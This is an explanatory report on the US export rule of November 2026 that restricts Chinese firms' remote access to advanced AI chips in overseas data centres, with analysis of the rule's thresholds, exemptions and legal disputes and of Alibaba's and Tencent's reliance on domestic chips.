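# Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese chips for AI training under the US export curbs of November 2026

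## Chips, training runs and US export rules before November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting Chinese companies' rental of advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. On 18 November the Chinese internet company Tencent told analysts that its next AI model would take longer to train. The rule took effect on 19 November. That day Tencent's rival Alibaba said that the current chips from its chip design subsidiary, T-Head, could already support the training of very large models, but that it was too early to know how the restrictions might affect its own models.

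### What training and inference ask of a chip

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the long computation that sets them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, defined training in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimisation algorithms evaluate the outputs and improve them. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, work out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter slightly. They repeat this many thousands of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

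As a common rule of thumb, a training run takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 licensing decisions, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit numbers common in training. If each chip achieved 40% of that peak, a share engineers call utilisation, the run would take about 950 years on one H200 and five weeks on 10,000.

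Keeping utilisation up across ten thousand chips is the hard part. Engineers usually split each batch among groups of chips, and every group must share its corrections with all the others before the next step can begin. One slow link can delay the whole run, and one failed chip can force it to restart from the last saved copy. Training also commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store the corrections and their running averages as well as the parameters. For the 100-billion-parameter model that comes to 1.6 terabytes, and an H200 holds 141 gigabytes. Each copy of the model must therefore be split across at least twelve chips, unless they keep fetching pieces of it from elsewhere, and the chips exchange partial results throughout every step.

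How well a training run goes depends on three pieces of hardware. The first is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor designed to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers right beside the processor and has a very wide connection to it. Without HBM, the processor would spend much of its time idle, waiting for data. The H200's HBM can deliver 4.8 terabytes a second.

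The links between chips also matter. Ordinary data-centre networking is much slower than HBM, so manufacturers build supernodes, which are groups of chips linked so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, each able to exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the rest. A chip's network connection to other racks typically carries a tenth of that or less. Engineers can therefore keep the most frequent exchanges of data inside a supernode and send only the less frequent ones over the slower network. Supernodes can also partly make up for weak chips, since a designer who cannot get faster processors can link more of them together.

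Inference is less demanding than training. Stored at one byte per parameter, the same 100-billion-parameter model takes up 100 gigabytes and fits on a single H200. Each request is independent of the next, so an operator can spread requests over many small groups of chips, in different buildings and from different manufacturers, and a failure in one group does not stop the others. The bottleneck also shifts to memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read all the parameters from memory to produce one token. An H200 can do this at most 48 times a second for a model of this size, however fast its arithmetic is, so operators answer many users with each read. A chip with modest arithmetic speed but good memory can therefore be quite good for inference even if it is a poor choice for training.

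Training and inference overlap somewhat in the chips they need. The largest models need several chips even for inference, and a busy service may run on supernodes to keep its costs down. Developers also now do part of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating those answers is inference, so weaker chips can do some of it.

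### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba is an e-commerce group that also runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, renting computing power and AI models to other companies. Its models are called Qwen. Its subsidiary T-Head (Pingtouge in Chinese) designs the group's AI chips, which it sells under the name Zhenwu. Ganglani (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong.

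Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and a very large video games business and, like Alibaba, sells cloud computing. Its models are called Hunyuan, or Hy for short, and the current generation is Hy4. According to Ganglani's figures, AI and cloud brought Alibaba 61.0 billion yuan ($9.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than a fifth of its revenue. Tencent does not report its cloud sales separately. It includes them with payments and other business services in a segment worth 63.6 billion yuan.

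### US controls from 2022 to October 2026

The US first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China as a class on 7 October 2022. BIS's stated reason, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, was that China was using such chips to design weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to surveil its citizens. The limits applied only to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia continued selling to China by introducing the A800 and H800, versions of its best products with slower links.

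BIS closed that route a year later with a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new test dropped link speed and was based on a chip's computing performance, both in total and relative to its silicon area. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is a little under 16,000.

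The 2023 controls also covered Chinese companies' overseas units. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply the chips to any company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, wherever the receiving unit was located. The requirement therefore applied to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba as well as to Alibaba in Hangzhou. Some exporters later doubted that it was still in force, because BIS had incorporated it into a broader Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the licence requirement had applied throughout.

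Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, complied with the 2023 limits. It had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth, which made it much more useful for inference than its TPP suggested. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer had customers for (Nvidia, 2025).

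The US government granted some H20 licences in August 2025, but they brought Nvidia only about $60 million. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had left the H20 out of its forecast but estimated it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the quarter if "geopolitical" issues went away. Nvidia was also asking for permission to sell China a modified chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's.

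After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could have Nvidia's H200. BIS changed its licensing policy to match on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It had previously presumed that it would refuse any application to export such chips to China. Under the new policy, it would review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and its nearest AMD equivalent, the MI325X, fall under those limits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, exceed both.

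The conditions were heavy:

- The exporter had to certify that American customers would face no delay, and that the exports would not divert factory capacity from chips for the United States.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export.
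- The buyer had to screen its own customers, so that a prohibited party could not use the chips over a network.

The January change covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' units elsewhere. In theory, Alibaba had a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in China than for one it owned in Malaysia.

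Washington licensed small quantities of chips in February. By July it had licensed a broader group of buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, was holding back its own import approvals, and the first deliveries, to Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, came only in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

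Two Reuters reports give the clearest account of the position just before the November rule. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The United States collected a 25% tariff on the chips, which were made in Taiwan, when they passed through the country on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason.

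The H200 and weaker chips could therefore be sold under licence to approved buyers in China, but Blackwell could not. It is less certain how many chips the buyers had. By the same account, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, enough for the five-week training run worked out above if a company used all of them for it. Far more chips had only reached Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) put the stockpile there at about 600,000, citing two people familiar with the matter. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to $4,000 per chip, because an H200 costs at least several times that. Either Nvidia booked most of the revenue in another period, or the stockpile is smaller than the two people believed, or many of the chips reached Hong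 Kong by another route.

### Why a Chinese company could rent what it could not buy

All of these controls applied only when somebody exported a chip, re-exported it or handed it over. Renting doesn't move the chip, because the customer uses it over a network, sending data and instructions and receiving the results.

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether selling computing capacity over the internet came under the export regulations. BIS (2009) replied in January that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, software or technical manuals that the provider sent to the customer could still count as exports, and an American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly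 assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Under the chip controls, Alibaba could not receive a B300 without a licence, at home or in Malaysia. But the 2009 opinion meant that a Malaysian or American operator could install B300s in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba, which could then train models on them just as if it owned them. For training, renting abroad was arguably better than buying the chips that were lawfully available, since the rented chips could be a generation newer than the H200.

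The US government knew about the gap but narrowed it only slightly. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in a May 2025 policy statement that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies might need a licence. The warning applied where the supplier knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it did not cover an ordinary commercial model such as Qwen or Hunyuan unless the supplier had specific knowledge of such a use. The January 2026 policy required buyers of H200s to control remote use of those chips, but it did not address Blackwell chips in third countries.

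In the same month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) described it as a response to concerns that Chinese entities were using offshore data centres to evade the chip controls. By then, renting chips through the cloud had become "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not get the hardware, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

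The 2009 opinion does not settle whether every such arrangement was lawful, because it dealt with a provider selling capacity to customers whose work it could not see. An operator that fills a building with chips for one Chinese tenant is closer to supplying the tenant, and supplying a Chinese company anywhere had required a licence since 2023. Lawyers dispute BIS's assertions in the November rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the assertions "significant but contestable". The case that ordinary renting was lawful is stronger, because BIS itself, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), presents the restriction on remote access as a new control that extends the existing ones.

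## What the US rule of November 2026 restricts, and Washington's case for it

Under the November rule, anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre supplying a lot of computing power to a Chinese company. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is itself an export, so the 2009 opinion remains partly in place. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule materially narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

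### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the requirement in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It applies to data centres "wherever located" that will give "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to or for certain companies. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran. The 2023 controls on buying chips use the same test.

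A seller needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the use, but the export regulations define knowledge broadly. It includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Under the 2009 opinion, a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

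The rule can apply even when the Chinese company is not the data centre's customer. According to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), a Japanese summary of the full rule, BIS counts computing power as "for" a Chinese company if the supplier knows that a customer from elsewhere is training a model on that company's behalf, involving it in the training or providing it with the model. If Alibaba hired a Singapore start-up to train the next Qwen on rented B300s and the supplier knew, the chips would need a licence just as if Alibaba had rented them.

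The requirement covers the chips, servers containing them, and the associated software and technology, but not HBM sold separately. A chip counts as advanced if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough, as Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains. BIS also removed the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content. As Morrison Foerster point out, an American chip remains under the control even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into its own server.

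BIS will review licence applications under the rule case by case, so the rule is not a ban. This standard is formally softer than the presumption of denial BIS had kept for chips going to Chinese companies' own data centres outside China, but it is unclear how many licences BIS will grant.

The rule also seems to leave a gap for data centres in the United States. All three triggers (export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country) involve chips abroad, and BIS's summary of the rule refers to overseas data centres. An operator in Virginia that buys its chips in the United States exports nothing, so the new section does not obviously cover renting those chips to a Chinese company.

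### How much computing power is "significant"

BIS applies the requirement only when the chips that a data centre makes available to such companies together exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, has the same arithmetic speed as the H200 but less memory. It does 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which excludes a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. That mode doubles the number on the data sheet but doesn't count towards TPP. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, and dividing 12,000,000 by that gives just under 758. An operator could therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Alibaba without a licence.

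It takes fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia rates the B300, in the version that goes into its 72-chip racks, at about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second. When a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results, so the B300's is about 15,000 × 4, or 60,000. The threshold therefore equals about 200 B300s, and a third rack would take an operator over it.

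Counting 4-bit operations makes the limit tighter than it looks, because most training still uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. At 8 bits, a B300 does about 5,000 trillion operations a second, roughly two and a half times as many as an H100, but its TPP is nearly four times as high. A company that rents B300s up to the threshold therefore gets about a third less useful training power than one that rents H100s up to the same threshold.

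The first Colossus cluster, which Elon Musk's xAI opened in 2024, had 100,000 H100s, about 130 times the threshold. The training run worked out earlier, for a model with 100 billion parameters, takes five weeks on 10,000 H200s. On a cluster at the threshold, it would take about 15 months with 757 H100s, or nearly two years with 200 B300s if the developer used 16-bit arithmetic throughout.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. Their combined TPP was about 32 million, so an operator renting out such a cluster today would need a licence. But the run took only 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 H100s could supply in five months. The threshold is low enough to keep a Chinese company from renting the chips it would need to train a leading model of 2026, but a developer willing to wait could still train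 a model that would have been good in 2024.

BIS adds "linked data centers" together when applying the limit, so a tenant can't stay under it by renting 700 H100s in each of ten linked sites. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough, even without a dedicated cable between the buildings.

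If the ten sites are truly separate, the rule does not add them together. Separate sites are poorly suited to training one large model but still quite usable for inference, so although BIS aims the control at both training and running advanced models, it will probably restrict training more.

The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese tenants in one building. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 H100s each, their combined computing power exceeds the threshold, though neither company's does alone. A cautious operator would add them together. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding as issues the industry should consider commenting on.

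### Chips already in place

BIS also requires a licence when a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold after the original export. Otherwise, a Malaysian operator could evade the rule by buying chips for a local bank and renting them to Tencent a month later. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must obtain the licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. The export regulations already treat a change in a product's end use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, so supplying the Chinese companies triggers the requirement even if the chips do not move.

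BIS gave data centres that were already serving Chinese companies 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

That threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that has all the chips it wants and expects to earn its income from renting them out. BIS allowed a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions, for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect.

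### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power used for "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies, saying they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption matters a good deal to Chinese internet companies, which use large numbers of AI chips to decide which product or video to show a customer next.

But the exemption is narrow. According to 日本時事新聞, it covers only AI whose sole purpose and use is to rank, filter and recommend products or content based on people's behaviour and purchases, and it comes with a reporting requirement. AI that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, nor does any system that incorporates such AI, even if that system also makes recommendations. So Alibaba could rent a large cluster abroad to rank the goods on its shopping sites, but it could not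 use the exemption for a shopping assistant built on Qwen.

The exemption is hard to enforce because the same chips can rank products or train a language model, and the two jobs may look much alike from outside. A supplier that relies on the exemption will have to trust its tenant's description of the work or find a way to check it.

### Licences for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the customer or the number of chips. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that somebody may pass the chips on without permission. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

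Companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They must identify every party to the transaction and its ultimate parent, the final destination, and each product's name, classification and TPP. BIS expects about 970 additional reports a year, taking a total of 440 hours and costing $16,720. That is about 27 minutes a report, which is unlikely to include the time needed to trace a customer's owners.

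An exporter can send B300s to a Microsoft data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor without a licence if it files the report. It needs a licence to send them to a Malaysian company's data centre there, even if all the tenants are Malaysian. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so Microsoft is still subject to the remote access control if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP in Johor to Alibaba.

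BIS also put pressure on the host governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and the consequences it lists include import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export control system. Import restrictions are an unusual threat in a rule about chip exports, and a country such as Malaysia, which sells a great deal to the United States, has reason to take it seriously. BIS may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List, its list of parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

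### Foundries, packagers and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The third part deals with manufacturing. Most chip designers have no factories, so a foundry makes their chips. Often another company packages them, which means mounting the finished silicon in its housing and connecting it to other components. The foundry sees the design but may not know what the product is for.

*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) requires the foundry or packager to presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS (2026) described three ways to do so in an April notice. They depend on whether BIS has approved the designer, whether the designer meets the criteria for an "authorized" designer, or whether an approved packager is involved. An approved packager could,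 for instance, confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion.

The November rule removes some of these ways out for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS wants more oversight of companies from certain countries when they use advanced factories in third countries. The change affects T-Head only as far as the company relies on foundries or packagers outside mainland China.

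BIS also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which sorted countries into groups and limited how much computing power many of them could import. BIS had never enforced the rule. The repeal ends the rule's controls on exporting the parameters of advanced models and its approval scheme for foreign data centres. BIS considered licence requirements based on destination and use a more effective way to control transfers of parameters.

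BIS kept two parts of the old framework, an exception that helps manufacturers ship chips between factories and the worldwide reach of the provision that applies US rules to chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, BIS would have little control over a B300 shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS also restored the licence requirements that had covered several groups of countries before the AI Diffusion Rule. Most US allies are outside those groups and the five newly listed countries, so a data centre in Japan or Germany generally needs no licence to receive the chips unless it will serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

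### Why the rule came in November

Washington had been preparing a rule of this kind for some time. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Shortly before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the measure could help the department answer its critics. NPR reported that Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. According to Newsweek, he told a Senate hearing on 3 December that the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

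The Megaspeed scandal explains the timing of the rule better than its contents. The House had already passed its own bill on remote access in January. The suspicions about Megaspeed concern the diversion of chips, which bears most directly on the licence requirement for Singapore and its neighbours.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

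### Washington's case

The US government argues that if Alibaba may not buy 10,000 B300s but may rent them in Johor, the 2023 controls on sales barely affect its training and only shift some of its spending to the data center's owner. In its announcement of the new rule, BIS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent companies from getting around those controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

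BIS is concerned that advanced models can aid the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". (It uses "Super Intelligence" throughout where others would write AI, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.) These concerns apply even if Alibaba and Tencent don't build weapons themselves, because a general-purpose model that writes good software for a bank can also help someone hack a bank's systems.

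Another argument for controlling training in particular is that a finished model can't be recalled, even if the developer loses access to the chips that trained it. Once the training run ends, the developer can copy the parameters to China and run them on much weaker chips, for any customer and any purpose. If the US government wants to affect what such a model can do, it has to act before or during training, while the developer still needs thousands of fast chips in one place. By this reasoning, the threshold and the recommender exemption look reasonably well designed, because they leave alone most small customers and a large commercial use that BIS considers harmless.

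BIS expects the restrictions to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips, but it does not claim that they will stop those companies from training models on other chips. Tencent's statement on 18 November that its next model would take longer to train is consistent with BIS's expectation, though it covers only one company and one model.

I find Washington's case incomplete because BIS gave no estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies were renting abroad (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026), so nobody can tell from the rule how much training it will hinder. I also find the threshold hard to reconcile with the H200 sales. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s under US licences, 13 times the amount that BIS now considers significant when a company rents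 it.

The two policies do not contradict each other outright, because both work through licences and the H200 is an older chip. But if 758 chips of that speed in Malaysia can threaten national security, Washington should explain why 10,000 in China were acceptable. One possible answer is that selling older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That argument would also apply to rentals, perhaps more strongly, because the owner of a rented chip can switch it off.

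### The legal objections

The most contentious part of the rule is BIS's claim about what its existing controls already covered. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS maintains that they applied to overseas data centres where a Chinese company had bought the chips or was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. The claim about purchased chips is uncontroversial. The claim about remote use would mean that a Malaysian operator that rented 60% of its capacity to Tencent in 2025 needed a licence for the chips, although many in the industry believed that it did not.

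BIS's case has some merit, because filling a building with chips for one dominant Chinese tenant is close to supplying that tenant. BIS also points out that it wrote the 2023 rule partly to prevent Chinese companies from training models in data centres abroad.

The case against seems stronger to me. BIS's 2009 opinion made no exception for a customer that used more than half of a provider's computing power. In the 2023 rule itself, BIS asked the public how it might deal with cloud services that gave Chinese companies access to controlled chips, which suggests that the rule did not already do so. Wiley's lawyers say flatly that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centres from providing such access.

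If BIS is right, some operators and their suppliers have already broken the law. Civil penalties for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction, which could be billions of dollars for a large cluster of Nvidia chips. Applying for one of the new licences could also be risky for these operators, since the application would presumably describe the earlier arrangement. Morrison Foerster advise companies to assess their enforcement risk promptly.

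BIS did not specify in its introduction what the "future export restrictions" in the 90-day provision would be or how long they would last. Morrison Foerster also asks how the provision fits with the recommender exemption. An operator that has rented chips to a Chinese company only for ranking videos would reasonably expect to need no licence, but may want BIS to confirm this before 17 February.

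A challenge to BIS's basic authority looks harder. The House bill on remote access suggests some doubt about whether BIS already had the power to regulate such access. BIS largely avoided the question by regulating the chips, which it has well-established authority over, and setting conditions on their use. Congress has also exempted export control rules from most of the usual requirements for advance public comment and from the usual route for challenging an agency's rules in court.

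Companies that want the rule changed will therefore have to rely mainly on persuading BIS. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can revise it afterwards. BIS has also published an FAQ and instructions for the reports that suppliers of US-headquartered companies must file, and has warned that the instructions may change.

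## Alibaba's claim that its own chips can train its next model

Alibaba reported its results for the September quarter on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, made his main claim about training in his opening remarks. According to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026), he said Qwen is already training its next model on T-Head's chips. He added that Model Studio, where Alibaba sells access to AI models, already runs inference on Chinese chips.

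### What Wu told analysts

Wu was more guarded about the rule itself, telling analysts it was "too early at this stage" to know how it might affect Qwen's development, Ganglani reported. He expected the rule to affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027 and called the supply chain uncertain. But he said that Alibaba's work on domestic computing power was ahead of its original expectations, and that its current T-Head chips were "already capable of fully supporting" the training of very large models.

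Chinese reports of the same answer differ on that last point. In 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：未来绝大部分模型会完全依赖于国产芯片做训练* (2026), Wu says that the new generation of T-Head chips will be fully able to support such training in the first quarter of 2027, and that Alibaba has already started training its next model on this year's generation. 时代财经's *吴泳铭：2027年后阿里绝大部分新增AI芯片将由平头哥和国产芯片供应* (2026) has the same wording about the first quarter, and Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) gives the same date in English.

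The Chinese version is probably closer to what Wu said. He normally answers analysts in Chinese through an interpreter, so the English quotation is probably a translation. The Chinese version also makes better sense. In it, next year's chips will be fully capable of the training, and this year's are already doing some of it. If that is right, Wu's claim of full capability was about a chip that had not yet gone into mass production. In both versions, training has begun on the current chips.

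Wu's confidence in the chips is compatible with his caution about Qwen, because the chips could be good enough to train a large model while Alibaba has too few of them. He expected T-Head to ramp up production in 2027 or 2028, after which Alibaba would be "in a better position to control and pace" the development of its models. This implies Alibaba doesn't fully control the pace now.

Wu's plans for allocating the chips also suggest a shortage. Yicai Global reported that T-Head's best products will go first to Alibaba's own models and its closest partners. For inference, Alibaba will buy a wider range of chips, including some from other Chinese manufacturers. Wu said Alibaba might export T-Head chips in the long run, but only after it had met demand in China, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正在评估算力出口规则对海外云业务的影响* (2026). He was still assessing how the rule would affect Alibaba's cloud business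 abroad, and thought its AI services there might need more foreign partners.

### What Alibaba did not disclose

Alibaba did not disclose how many T-Head chips it is using to train its next model, how large the model is, which stage of training the chips are used for, or whether it is also using Nvidia chips. Wu also gave no completion date or utilisation figure. None of these details appear in his opening remarks or in press reports of his answers.

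The number of chips matters because developers usually make many small trial runs before a large one. A team could fairly say it had started training the next Qwen on its own chips whether it had trained a small version on 200 of them or committed 20,000 for three months. Alibaba Cloud has said that a single cluster of its next supernodes can grow to 500,000 chips (凤凰网科技, *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正使用自研芯片训练下一款新模型*, 2026), but that is the most the network design allows, and the product isn't on sale yet.

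Alibaba's latest release and its published plans give a better idea of the model's size. Its newest model on 19 November was Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion "backbone" parameters. In September, Alibaba announced that the next two series after Qwen 4, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, would grow to between 5 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). If the model now in training is Qwen 4.5, it could be at least twice the size of Qwen4-Max. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 5-trillion-parameter model takes 80 terabytes of memory, which would fill about 570 H200s before the chips had processed any text. But Wu did not name the model, and it could also be a smaller member of the family.

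Even the total number of parameters would not be enough to work out how much computing the run needs. Many large models now use only a small part of the network for each token, and N in the 6ND rule is then roughly the number of parameters used per token. Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, for example, has 280 billion parameters but uses only 14 billion for each token, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Using the total in the formula would overestimate the computing by a factor of 20. Alibaba has not given either number for the next Qwen, or the amount of training data.

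The most important omission from Alibaba's claim is probably the stage of training it refers to. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. Post-training then uses worked examples and reinforcement learning to turn the model into a useful assistant or software agent. Post-training often needs less computing, and weaker chips can do more of it than of pre-training.

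Wu mentioned both stages only when he predicted that Alibaba, its partners and its customers would come to rely entirely on Chinese chips to train the vast majority of their models, "whether pre-training or post-training". He used only the general word for training when he talked about the current run, and that word can mean either stage.

A developer can also release a new model without any new pre-training. The Chinese company Zhipu did so with GLM-5.3, released two days before Alibaba's call. Zhipu kept the previous version's base model and credited the improvement mainly to post-training, Global Times reported. Alibaba itself used automated training experiments and post-training to raise Qwen3.8-Max's score on a widely used index of model quality from 40 to 45, according to Media OutReach Newswire. So the "next model" could be a version of Qwen 4 with further post-training on T-Head chips.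 That would be useful to Alibaba, but much weaker evidence that the company can do without Nvidia.

Alibaba may well be using Nvidia chips too. It had Washington's approval to buy H200s, and any large clusters it already rented abroad could keep running during the rule's grace period. A company can run experiments or prepare data on one kind of chip and do the main run on another. Splitting a single pre-training run between Nvidia and T-Head chips is harder, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step.

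Wu's predictions also suggest that Alibaba still uses a mixture of Chinese and foreign chips. He predicted that most models will rely entirely on Chinese chips in the future, so presumably they do not yet. According to 时代财经, he expected T-Head to supply most of Alibaba's additional AI chips only after 2027. Yicai Global reported that he contrasted the coming years with a period in which Alibaba had relied mainly on chips from outside suppliers. None of this shows which chips are training the next Qwen, but it makes a training run entirely on Chinese chips less likely than the headlines suggested.

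Alibaba has reasons to withhold these details even if they are flattering. A chip count would help competitors estimate when the next model will arrive, and naming a foreign supplier of Nvidia chips could draw the attention of BIS. Its silence therefore isn't strong evidence that the run is small. But without these details, outsiders can be fairly confident only that some of the training for some future Qwen model is taking place on T-Head chips.

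### The Zhenwu roadmap

Wu also set out when T-Head's next chips should arrive. In the 中财网 transcript the dates are as follows:

| Chip | Status or plan on 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Zhenwu M890 | Supernodes available to cloud customers since August 2026 and now in commercial use at scale |
| Zhenwu V900 | Mass production from the first quarter of 2027; clusters of supernodes in commercial use at scale in the second quarter |
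| J900 | 2028 |

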